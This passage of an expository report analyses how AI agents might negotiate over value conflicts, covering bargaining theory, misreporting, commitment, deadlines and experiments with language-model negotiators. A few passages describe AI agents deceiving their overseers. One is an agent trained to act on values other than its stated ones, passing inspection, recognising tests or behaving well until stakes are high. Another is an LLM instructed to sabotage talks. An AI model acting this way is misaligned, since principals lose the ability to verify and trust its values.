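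These solutions use the fallback both as a floor below which an agent will refuse a deal and as the point from which they measure gains. The objection applies mainly to the second use. A developer that simulates the negotiation could keep the real fallback as a floor but measure gains from a more neutral point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose such a point because their bargainers are moral theories, which can't literally leave a negotiation. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each party and a lottery in which a randomly chosen party decides.

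In the hospital example, the agents' worst outcomes are (0, 0), and measuring from there still makes the threat rule the Nash solution. Measuring from a fair lottery over which agent decides, which gives (5, 5), moves the Nash solution only slightly, to about (6.9, 6.1). Both deals leave S above its real fallback of 5, so a developer could avoid most of the shift towards S and still offer both agents something better than no agreement.

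This separation has limits. If S's fallback were 6.5, the threat rule would fall below the floor, and the developer would have to concede something to S because S's position would be stronger. If C and S are real negotiators, the developer also can't stop S from turning down a gain of 1 in the hope of more.

### When the agents disagree about fairness

With the original fallback, the four solutions in the table are almost identical, so it hardly matters which one the agents accept. The choice matters much more with the new fallback. Suppose C's developer trained it to accept only the utilitarian solution and S's developer trained it to accept only the egalitarian one. C insists on 7 and S on about 7.5. No deal provides both, so they end up with the fallback, (2, 5). Either solution would have given C at least 4.5 and S at least 6.

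Each agent follows a rule that treats the two sides impartially and that many people would call fair, so neither is being selfish in the ordinary sense. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a disagreement over the principle for choosing among deals that would benefit everyone. They expect it to arise when different organisations train agents separately and the agents meet only after deployment.

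Simple games illustrate the differences between three kinds of cooperation problem. In one game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky, and both get 0 if their choices differ.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

In pure coordination, the players don't care which composer they hear as long as they choose the same one. In the symmetric problem they have preferences, but a coin toss gives each an expected 2.5, which satisfies every impartial standard of fairness. The asymmetric problem has no such obvious answer, because Bach has the largest total payoff, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them, worth (3, 1.5), has the largest Nash product.

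Standards of fairness can still rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues argue that if the two matching outcomes were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour the second, even though it is Pareto-efficient.

### The learning experiments

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents could handle these problems. They used two social dilemmas, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which agents collect coins on a grid, each with one obvious way to cooperate. They also used two asymmetric bargaining problems: the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), and a modified version of the coin game.

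In the modified coin game, the players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the same colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if the players always take the cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. Under a fairness rule that penalizes inequality, the other player can therefore occasionally take a disagreement coin.

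The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. With the first, LOLA, each agent considers how its own learning will affect what the other learns. With the second, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns to cooperate in whatever way maximises a given welfare function, a formula for how good an outcome is for the group, and it punishes a partner that seems to defect. Some tit-for-tat agents had a utilitarian welfare function and others an "inequity-averse" one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

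The researchers tested pairs of agents that had not trained together. On their scale, 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the welfare functions. In the social dilemmas, these agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. In the modified coin game, a utilitarian tit-for-tat agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian but only 0.12 with an inequity-averse partner.

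The tit-for-tat agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat the mismatch as defection, but they had no way to respond to it. In the coin game, they sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. The coin game failure seems more worrying for AI systems, because both sides can believe they are enforcing a fair rule while making each other worse off.

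These results show what can happen when agents have different norms, but not how often training will produce such agents. The researchers gave the tit-for-tat agents their welfare functions, and in Bach or Stravinsky they discarded utilitarian agents that had learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the modified coin game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, so pairing agents with supposedly different norms had little additional effect. The agents were also small neural networks that knew each other's rewards and had no language for discussing the problem. Agents that can explain what they are doing might avoid some of the mistaken punishment, but explaining a fairness rule doesn't persuade others to adopt it.

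### Flexible agents and their cost

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to make agents "norm-adaptive", or able to follow different fairness rules in different circumstances. Their version of tit-for-tat takes a list of welfare functions instead of one. It starts with one function and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following another on the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed functions. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common. In the modified coin game, the utilitarian agent that had scored 0.12 with an inequity-averse partner scored 0.69 with one whose list contained both functions.

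But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts both welfare functions and meets an agent that accepts only the inequity-averse one, it will follow that one. Each developer would like its own agent to be stubborn and the other's to be flexible, but if both act on this, both agents will be stubborn and can again fail to agree.

Stubbornness is a bad strategy against another stubborn agent. If each agent sticks to the norm that suits it better, and each norm is an equilibrium when both follow it, neither agent can do better than it would have by giving in, because the best response to a partner that follows a norm is to follow the same norm. In the asymmetric game, the first player then gets at most 2 per round and the second at most 1, and both get 0 if they keep choosing different composers. This gives developers a reason to build in some flexibility, but it doesn't determine which agent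 should give in.

Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents to discuss which principles they should use, including the axioms behind the different bargaining solutions. This would probably work best before the agents know the details of their dispute. Once C and S have seen the table for the new fallback, C knows that the utilitarian solution is worth 7 to it and the egalitarian one 4.5, so a debate about axioms may turn into the same negotiation over payoffs.

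A procedure that Kıbrıs attributes to van Damme (1986) settles the dispute mechanically. Each agent names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions conflict, the procedure removes every deal that gives an agent more than it asked for, then applies both solutions again to the remaining deals. Suppose S's fallback is 5, C names the Nash solution, and S names Kalai-Smorodinsky. S's solution initially gives C about 5.03, then 5.21 after one round of cuts and 5.30 after two, and it continues to approach the Nash solution's 5.38. C's solution stays the same because contraction independence means the cuts don't affect it, while S's solution changes each time the cuts lower the most S could get.

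Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium of this game is for both agents to name the Nash solution. This supports the Nash solution as a common standard, but only among agents that have already agreed to settle their differences this way. S might refuse, since it can see that this procedure favours C's solution over its own.

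## Hidden values, false claims and threats

Bargaining solutions take each agent's utilities and fallback as given. In practice the agents have to report them, and an agent can often do better by misreporting them. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument for value negotiation, that agents can state their values truthfully enough to bargain.

### What a lie can gain

Suppose C and S report their fallbacks to a program that applies the Nash solution. If both are honest, they get the threat rule. But a false claim by S changes the deal as much as a real improvement in its fallback would. If S claims a fallback of 5 instead of its true 1, it gets about 6.9 instead of 6, and C gets about 5.4 instead of 7. Each further point S claims gains it another half point, until no deal that meets its claim would leave C above C's own fallback.

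C can lie too. The table shows the results if each agent either tells the truth or claims a fallback of 7.

| | S tells the truth | S claims 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C tells the truth | (7, 6) | (3.6, 7.9) |
| C claims 7 | (8.25, 3.5) | (2, 1) |

If both agents claim 7, no rule or mixture gives both what they say they need, so the talks fail and they get (2, 1). Each agent gains by lying to an honest partner, so mutual honesty is not an equilibrium. One agent lying while the other tells the truth is an equilibrium, but each would rather be the liar.

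Modest lies do less harm. If both agents claim 5, their exaggerations nearly cancel out and the program picks about (6.9, 6.1). Lying is still dangerous because neither agent knows how much the other will exaggerate.

S can also gain while reporting its fallback honestly. If it says the threat rule is worth 4 to it instead of 6, the program will compensate by applying "always disclose" to about 11% of cases. S's real utility rises to 6.4 and C's falls to 6.25. A reply to *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* raises this objection to the proposal that agents begin by sharing their values. An agent could alter the values it shares so that the resulting equilibria favour it. The reply adds that making both agents commit to their stated values in advance would help only partly, because an agent could predict the other's values and distort its own to suit.

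### Why honesty has a price

One might hope to design a procedure in which lying never pays and the agents still reach every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible in a simple kind of trade. Their theorem has these conditions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object, and a single buyer wants it.
- Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for the other's value. The two values are independent.
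- Each value can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Neither trader is averse to risk, and a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not it ends up with the object.

Under these conditions, no procedure can do all three of the following without an outside subsidy: make honest reporting an equilibrium, leave every trader expecting to do at least as well as it would by staying out, and transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

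Suppose a seller and a buyer each value a bicycle at between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, the seller asks for two thirds of their own valuation plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus $8.33. A seller who values the bicycle at $50 therefore asks for $58.33, and a buyer who values it at $70 offers $55. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them $20 better off in total.

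In this equilibrium, the two trade only if their values differ by at least $25. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two still capture about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure with voluntary participation can achieve higher expected gains in this example.

The subsidy is needed to remove the traders' reason to lie. Suppose the buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither trader can then improve its own price by lying. But in the example the buyer pays $50 and the seller receives $70, so someone else has to provide $20. Averaged over all possible pairs of values, the subsidy is about $16.67, which equals the expected gain from trade. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula, this is also the smallest subsidy that would work.

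The theorem depends on the traders being unsure about a whole range of values. Suppose instead that the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, and neither trader has a reason to lie. But if every value in between has even a small probability, no procedure can be fully efficient.

### What carries over to values

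C and S don't pay each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even in ordinary trade, its result depends on its assumptions about money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if, for example, they are risk-averse enough.

The underlying problem does carry over. Suppose S's fallback is either 1 or 7.5, with equal probability, and only S knows which. If the fallback is 7.5, S will refuse the threat rule but accept a mixture worth 7.5 to S and about 4.4 to C. If C always offers that mixture when S claims a fallback of 7.5, S will claim 7.5 whether or not it is true. C has three possible policies.

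| C's policy | How often talks fail | C's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer only the threat rule | 50% | 4.5 |
| Accept every claim of 7.5 | Never | 4.4 |
| Accept such claims, but break off about 23% of the talks in which S makes one | 12% | 5.4 |

The last policy works because S gains nothing by lying. With a real fallback of 1, S gets 6 if it is honest. If it lies, it has a 77% chance of 7.5 and a 23% chance of 1, which also averages 6. C does best with this policy, but because the agents can't use money to encourage honesty, C has to abandon some talks with an honest S that could have succeeded.

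C gains less by offering only the threat rule, but the offer is strategy-proof because S can only accept or refuse, so it can't gain by misreporting anything. The first premise can therefore be weaker, since agents that respond to a fixed proposal don't need to state their values. But someone still has to know enough about those values to propose a good rule.

### Binding oneself to a demand

An agent can also gain without lying, by giving up its freedom to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which it forfeits $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. It can then truthfully say that it won't pay more, and a seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all will accept.

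In the hospital example, S could bind itself to refuse any deal worth less than 8.5 to it. C could then get at most about 2.6, which is better than its fallback of 2, so it would accept. If C bound itself first to a demand of 9, S would have to accept 2. But if both bind themselves before learning the other's demand, no deal satisfies both and they get their fallbacks, (2, 1). Schelling describes the same stalemate between two bargainers who each sign a binding demand while the other's letter is still in the post.

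AI agents seem well suited to this tactic. Schelling notes that a principal can bind itself by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see that they are hard to change. A developer that gives an agent a fixed minimum and lets it negotiate unattended does much the same, perhaps without meaning to. These commitments can sometimes be undone. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Similarly, C's developer could ask S's developer to change S's instructions, which would move the negotiation from the agents to the developers.

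An agent may try to bind itself without knowing whether the commitment will hold. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises a model by Crawford (1982) in which each bargainer has private information about how much it would lose by backing down. Crawford showed that the talks can fail, and that if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure.

A simplified version with the hospital's numbers shows why agents that can easily back down might not find it easier to agree. Suppose C tries to bind itself to 9 and S to 8.5, and each attempt works half the time. If only one works, the other agent gives in. If neither works, they settle on the threat rule. If both work, the talks fail. Each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does. But if both try, the talks fail a quarter of the time, and C expects about 5.2 and S about 4.4, which is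 worse for both than the threat rule. If attempts worked only 10% of the time, both agents would still try, and the talks would fail 1% of the time. At 90%, an agent that expected the other to try would do better not to.

Agents are therefore tempted to make weak commitments, but these do little damage. Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches a generalised Nash solution, which allows for unequal bargaining power. Developers could limit the harm from threats by letting principals override an agent's demands at any time. But, as with fairness rules, each developer would want the other side's agent to be the flexible one.

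### Inspection, reputation and mediators

*Inspection.* Schelling observes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, and gives the example of a bargainer who proves its costs with audited accounts. If S says a new law has raised its fallback to 5, a lawyer can check the law. It is harder to check how much S values each rule. Others could read S's prompt, but an AI system may not act on the values in its prompt. Suppose the prompt says the threat rule is worth 6, but training has made S act as if it were worth 4. S would pass the inspection and then push for more disclosure than its stated values justify. Even after agreeing to the threat rule, it might treat ordinary anger as a serious threat.

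Observing S's choices in many practice cases would be better evidence than reading its prompt, unless S can recognise a test and behave differently. An inspection tool that exposed S's lies would also make its real threats more credible, because a binding demand works only if the other side can see that it is binding.

*Repeated dealings.* If C and S negotiate often, a lie by S in one negotiation could make C trust S less in the next. But C has to find out about the lie, and lies about fallbacks are hard to detect because once the agents agree, nobody sees what S would have got without a deal. Repetition can also encourage stubbornness. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

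A good record is also less informative if the agent can change. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, warn that a company could change how its agent negotiates by replacing the model behind it, without the other side noticing. An agent whose real values differ from its stated ones might also behave well in small negotiations and act on its real values only when the stakes are high.

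The agents could report their values privately to a mediator, which would then choose the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure while giving the agents no reason to lie, a result called the revelation principle. The mediator asks for their true values, works out what each agent would have done in the original procedure, and applies the result. In the bicycle example, the mediator would receive values of $50 and $70 and announce that there is no sale. The agents can safely be honest because the mediator shades their bids for them, so the same trades still fail.

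A mediator with its own resources can do better. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a proof by McAfee that trade can be efficient if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party covers any shortfall. It also cites results that trade approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But the hospital needs a single rule for everyone, so C can't look for a better offer from another S.

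If S's stated values differ from those it acts on, a well-designed mediator gives it a reason to report the ones it acts on. This helps the mediator predict what S will accept. But if training has left S with values that its principals don't share, an honest report will produce a deal that suits S rather than them. The method also assumes that agents respond to incentives as the theory predicts, which researchers can test.

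### Experiments with language models

LLM-Deliberation is an early benchmark for negotiation between language models. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over five issues in a project such as building an airport. The agents included the project's proposer, a funder with a veto, and parties that opposed the project or wanted to restrict it. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it could accept.

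After 24 turns, the proposer made a final offer, which succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals met this condition.

The researchers told most agents to seek a balanced compromise. In some runs, they told one or two agents to be greedy, which meant maximising their own score while still aiming for a deal. In others, they told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party.

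| Agents, all using GPT-4 | Successful final deals |
| --- | --- |
| All willing to compromise | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that stood to benefit from the project | 65% |
| One greedy party that wanted restrictions | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| Saboteur that chose its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

The researchers ran each version only 20 times, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The saboteur's games also had a stricter test, because a deal had to satisfy all five other parties. The drop to 27% with a greedy proposer is too large to dismiss as chance. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that someone could exploit this with a proposer that deceives a moderator by pretending to compromise, but they didn't test such an agent.

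When the talks succeeded, a greedy agent sometimes got more at the others' expense. This fits the table of false fallbacks, where a demanding agent gains if the others give way and everyone loses if they don't. But the researchers didn't tell the greedy agents to lie about their minimums, so the experiment is better evidence about hard bargaining than about false claims.

GPT-4, the stronger model, was better than GPT-3.5 at keeping its values secret and at guessing those of others. GPT-3.5 revealed information about its scores in 25% of its public messages, despite instructions not to, while GPT-4 never did. Before any discussion, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the parties' preferred options, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5. An agent that can guess another's values from the other's role is harder to fool, so greater ability could help both liars and their targets.

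GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps its prompt included. Newer models have long since replaced those in the study (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and versions of Gemini, Llama and Mixtral), so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, would bid honestly in an auction where, in theory, they had no reason to lie. Newer models have also superseded these two. The highest bidder wins the auction but pays the second-highest bid. The bidders' values were 40, 65 and 90, so with honest bidding the winner bids 90 and pays 65. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1's was exactly 90 in only one of 30, although the bidder with the highest value won every time.

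This shows that two models can respond differently to the same incentives, but it is weak evidence of strategic lying. Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than one point below 90. If the other bids were honest, any bid above 65 would win at the same price, so the errors would not affect the result. They look more like imprecision than an attempt to gain an advantage.

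In a second task, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the maximum total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum.

| Model and procedure | Agreements | Share of maximum value when they agreed |
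| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, free conversation | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1, structured offers | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, structured offers with checks | 100% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured offers | 100% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured offers with checks | 100% | 83% |

After rereading the failed Llama 3.1 conversations, Albayaydh and Zhao concluded that the real agreement rate in free conversation was about 97%. But in free conversation the agents did no better than an equal split, which they could have chosen without knowing anything about each other's values. Structured offers helped Llama 4 Scout more than Llama 3.1.

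The checks made results more consistent, especially for Llama 3.1. They confirm that a message follows the negotiation's rules, such as keeping bids sealed until the auction closes, but not that an agent acts on its stated values. A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, produced one agreement in 24 attempts. The researchers hadn't varied the instructions as planned and ran out of computing quota, so this result is weak evidence about three-way bargaining in general.

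*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that negotiation can go wrong even when each negotiator knows every player's preferences. The benchmark's games are based on position papers that participants wrote for a role-play of climate talks. GPT-5.2 extracted the parties' goals and possible actions from these papers. The resulting games have 22 players and 45 goals, and the players make binding deals in pairs. The negotiators are search programs rather than language models.

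The researchers compared the players' total payoff with what they would get by acting alone. Programs that assumed others would carry out credible threats gained 26.6 points, and programs that considered only the immediate payoff gained 18.9. Programs that avoided risky deals because they expected to achieve all their own goals anyway lost 82.7, though the size of that loss is very uncertain because its standard error is about 51.

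Preparing for threats wasn't always the best policy. Benac and colleagues also generated artificial games in which most goals harmed most players. When the players' interests were strongly opposed, the programs that expected threats did about 186 points worse than acting alone. These programs counted a threat as credible only if it wouldn't hurt anyone needed to carry it out. Schelling's bargainers can also make threats credible when carrying them out would hurt the bargainers themselves, by binding themselves in advance to follow through.

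Some of the artificial games included a trap that works without deception. One player offers a deal that combines a shared goal, worth 30 to each side, with a second goal worth 10 to the proposer and −25 to its partner. A partner that looks only at the immediate payoff accepts the deal for a net gain of 5, though it could have refused and still achieved the shared goal later for the full 30.

The benchmark also shows that values can be hard to identify even when nobody is lying. When the researchers ran their extraction process five times on the same papers, the lists of goals had an average similarity of 0.79, where 1 means identical. The lists of actions were more consistent, at 0.96. Some of the variation in the goals may be only in the wording, since the measure compares the goals' labels. But an agent that negotiates from its principal's documents could start with a slightly different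 set of goals each time.

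## What time pressure does to negotiation

Time can limit a negotiation in two ways. A deal may be worth less the longer the agents take to reach it, and there may be a deadline after which the fallback takes effect. In the hospital example, delay makes a deal worth less if people at risk go unprotected each week that C and S keep talking. There is a deadline if the assistant goes into service on Monday with or without a rule.

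The third premise of the argument for value negotiation is that the agents find a worthwhile agreement in the time they have. In the simplest models they always do, and time pressure only changes who gets the better deal. Experiments with people and language models are less encouraging.

### Costly delay favours the patient agent

The standard model of how delay affects bargaining comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982). Two agents divide a pie of size 1, which stands for everything they could gain by agreeing. They take turns proposing a split, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agent's share by that agent's discount factor, δ₁ for the first proposer and δ₂ for the other.

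An agent should accept an offer if it is worth at least as much as refusing and making the next proposal. Suppose agent 1 keeps x whenever it proposes and agent 2 keeps y whenever it proposes. Agent 2 could refuse and get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to it now, so agent 1 offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. Agent 2 reasons the same way when it proposes. This gives two equations:

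1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Solving them gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

*Information Bargaining* (2025) sets out Rubinstein's full result. The model has only one equilibrium in which neither agent relies on threats it would not carry out, and in that equilibrium the agents agree in the first round.

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.53 of the pie, a small advantage for going first. If the other agent's factor falls to 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.71. If the two agents' factors are then swapped, the first proposer gets only 0.36.

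The formula does not include the reason an agent is in a hurry. In the hospital example, S may be impatient because people could be hurt while there is no rule, and C may lose less from waiting. The next table applies Rubinstein's reasoning to the hospital's numbers, with C proposing first. Each round of delay leaves C with 90% of its gain over its fallback, and the first column gives the corresponding percentage for S.

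| Share of S's gain that survives a round | Utility to C | Utility to S | Cases under "never disclose" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5% |
| 80% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 50% | 8.8 | 2.4 | 61% |

The threat rule governs the remaining cases. As safety becomes more urgent to S, the agreed rule protects fewer people.

Faster agents would not remove this bias. Suppose C and S exchange offers so quickly that they lose only 1% and 2% of the pie per round, instead of 10% and 20%. The patient agent then gets 0.67 of the pie if it goes first and 0.66 if it goes second, so going first hardly matters. But its share is still about two thirds, because the other agent still loses twice as much from each hour of delay.

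There is some evidence that patience helps in real bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a 2020 analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations that found more patient buyers got lower prices.

### Patience as a setting

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested the effect of patience on language models. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts, with a seller and a buyer making alternating offers for up to ten rounds. The prompts gave both agents' discount factors, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The experiments included 9,840 negotiations in total.

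The more patient agents did get more, but by less than theory predicts.

| Discount factors | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

Liang and Xu found that four factors (patience, model tier, buyer type and who proposed first) together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and they attribute 90% of that explained variation to patience. Going first made almost no difference. The buyer's average share also depended on the model, ranging from 38% when two copies of GPT-5.2 negotiated to 91% when two copies of Qwen3-Max did.

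The agents also took longer to reach a deal than the theory predicts, averaging 2.98 rounds in the main experiment instead of 1.25, though they did reach one 98.9% of the time. Under the discounting specified in their prompts, they lost about a third of the possible gains to delay and other inefficiencies. This loss is partly notional, since a round between language models takes seconds and a company may lose nothing by waiting that long.

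Liang and Xu therefore distinguish how much delay actually harms the principal from the discount factor in the agent's prompt, which the principal can choose freely. S's developer could tell S to negotiate as though it were in no hurry, even if its principals need a rule soon. This would protect urgent values from a bad deal, but C's developer could do the same. In the experiment, negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds when both agents had discount factors of 0.9, compared with 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. If both developers keep raising their agents' patience, the people who need a rule will wait longer for it.

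### A known deadline favours whoever makes the last offer

With a fixed deadline, the agents can work backwards from the final round. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) analyses a negotiation in which agent A proposes first and the pie shrinks by a discount factor δ each round, then is worth nothing to either agent after round n.

- With one round, A can demand the whole pie, because B gets nothing if it refuses.
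- With two rounds, B can demand everything in the second. By then the pie has shrunk to δ, so A must offer B δ in the first round and keeps 1 − δ.
- With three rounds, A makes the last proposal. It would get δ² in round three, so B would have to offer it δ² in round two and would keep δ − δ². In round one A offers B that amount and keeps 1 − δ + δ².

Each extra round adds another term with the opposite sign. The table shows A's share when δ is 0.9.

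| Number of rounds | Agent that would propose last | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 |
| 3 | A | 0.91 |
| 4 | B | 0.18 |
| 10 | B | 0.34 |
| 11 | A | 0.69 |
| 20 | B | 0.46 |
| 21 | A | 0.58 |
| No deadline | Neither | 0.53 |

In theory, the agents agree in the first round, but what would happen in the last round still determines the split. As the deadline moves further away, discounting weakens this effect and A's share approaches Rubinstein's 0.53. Without discounting, the agent that would propose last gets the whole pie, however many rounds there are.

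In the hospital example, suppose there is time for only one offer before Monday. If S makes it, S can propose "always disclose" in 71% of cases and the threat rule in the rest. That leaves C with its fallback of 2 and gives S almost 8.9. If C makes the offer, it can get 9.5 and leave S with 1. Whoever sets the timetable may therefore have more influence over the rule than the patients or the people at risk.

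One remedy is to end the talks at random instead of at a fixed time. Liang and Xu note that a discount factor can also represent the chance that talks break down between rounds. If there is a 10% chance of breakdown after each refusal and delay does no other harm, each agent has an effective discount factor of 0.9. The first proposer then gets 0.53, and the agents never know in advance which round will be the last. But this works well only if the agents agree quickly. Agents that needed three rounds would lose 19% of their negotiations to breakdowns.

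### What people do before a deadline

In these simple models, fully informed agents settle in the first round, but people often wait until the end. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied this tendency in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2021) reports that even complete information did little to speed up agreement in those experiments. It also cites other experiments in which most agreements came in the final seconds.

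*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) summarises the same literature, including experiments by Carnevale and Lawler (1986) and a meta-analysis by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998). People concede more as a deadline approaches, and agreements cluster near it. But individualistic negotiators tend to reach a poor agreement or none. This is a concern for value negotiation because C and S, as described so far, are individualistic, since each maximises only its own utility.

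Waiting can be sensible if the agents are unsure of each other's limits, since an early concession may look like weakness. But waiting also leaves no time to correct a misjudgement. Bannikova and colleagues cite work suggesting that between a third and more than half of negotiations may fail before the deadline, depending on the setting.

However, Bannikova and colleagues also report Moore's (2004) finding that a moderate deadline improves the outcome. Moore found that negotiators expect to lose by revealing their own deadline, although theory predicts otherwise. If S must stop talking on Monday, C must also reach a deal with S by Monday, and if C doesn't know this, it may still be holding out when time runs out.

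### Settling several issues at once

An AI system's rules cover many issues, so its designers have to decide whether agents should negotiate them together. Fatima and colleagues compare three procedures. In a package deal, each offer covers every issue, and the other agent accepts or rejects all of it. In simultaneous negotiation, the agents divide the issues into groups and negotiate all the groups at the same time, but settle each one separately. In sequential negotiation, they settle one group after another.

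The package deal has an advantage because it allows trades across all the issues. In one of the paper's examples, the agents divide three pies with a two-round deadline and a discount factor of 0.5. A full share of each pie has these values:

| | Pie 1 | Pie 2 | Pie 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Value to B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B could wait until the second round and take all three pies at half their original size, for a total of 0.875, so A must offer B that much in the first round. In a package deal, A gives B seven eighths of pie 1, which is a small loss for A, and keeps everything else. A gets 5.125 and B gets 0.875. If the agents settle pie 3 separately, A has to give B half of it, although A values that pie twelve times as much as B does. A then gets 3.75 and B still gets 0.875.

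Fatima and colleagues prove that the package deal is optimal for both agents in the settings they study, including when the agents are uncertain about each other's utilities. One agent can still get all of the improvement, as A does in this example, because A only has to match what B could get by waiting.

Sequential negotiation also takes longer. With full information, the agents settle one group per round, so ten groups take ten rounds, while the other two procedures take one. For value negotiation, this is a reason not to settle a rule on confidentiality first and a rule on safety a month later. But the proof assumes that each agent adds up its utilities across issues, so a large enough gain on one issue can always make up for a loss on another. Like Nash's model, it does not cover agents that treat some values as absolute.

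### Many agents and a default

A group of more than two agents can vote repeatedly until enough of them support the same option. Bannikova and colleagues model a hiring committee that must choose a candidate before a deadline or hire nobody, which every member considers the worst outcome. The members first vote for their favourites. In each later round, members who want to change their vote say so, and one of them is chosen at random to change it. The deadline is the number of vote changes allowed.

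Suppose three members must agree unanimously and have time for two changes.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ames | Bell | Cole |
| 2 | Bell | Cole | Ames |
| 3 | Cole | Ames | Bell |

Each candidate starts with one vote. If nobody changes now, there won't be time to agree, so all three members ask to change. The deadline produces an agreement, but the draw determines which candidate is hired. If it picks member 1, that member switches to Bell. Member 3 must then also switch to Bell, their last choice, because hiring nobody would be worse. If the draw picks member 2 instead, Cole wins, and if it picks member 3, Ames wins.

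Bannikova and colleagues prove that members who vote strategically in this way reach a decision if and only if some option starts close enough to the required majority for the remaining vote changes to make up the difference. If ten members must agree unanimously and have time for four changes, some option must start with at least six votes.

A longer deadline makes agreement more likely but can let a less popular option win. In simulations, ten voters always reached unanimity once they had time for six to eight changes, depending on the data. Thirty voters needed time for 19 to 25 changes. When ten voters had time for six changes or fewer, any option that won had led or tied for the lead in the first round. With time for nine or more, the least popular winner in 30,000 runs trailed the original leader by up to one first-round vote on average.

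The researchers also had 72 students play the game in groups of eight for course credit. The students received nothing if their group failed to agree.

| Players | Games that ended in agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Eight students | 105 of 120 (88%) |
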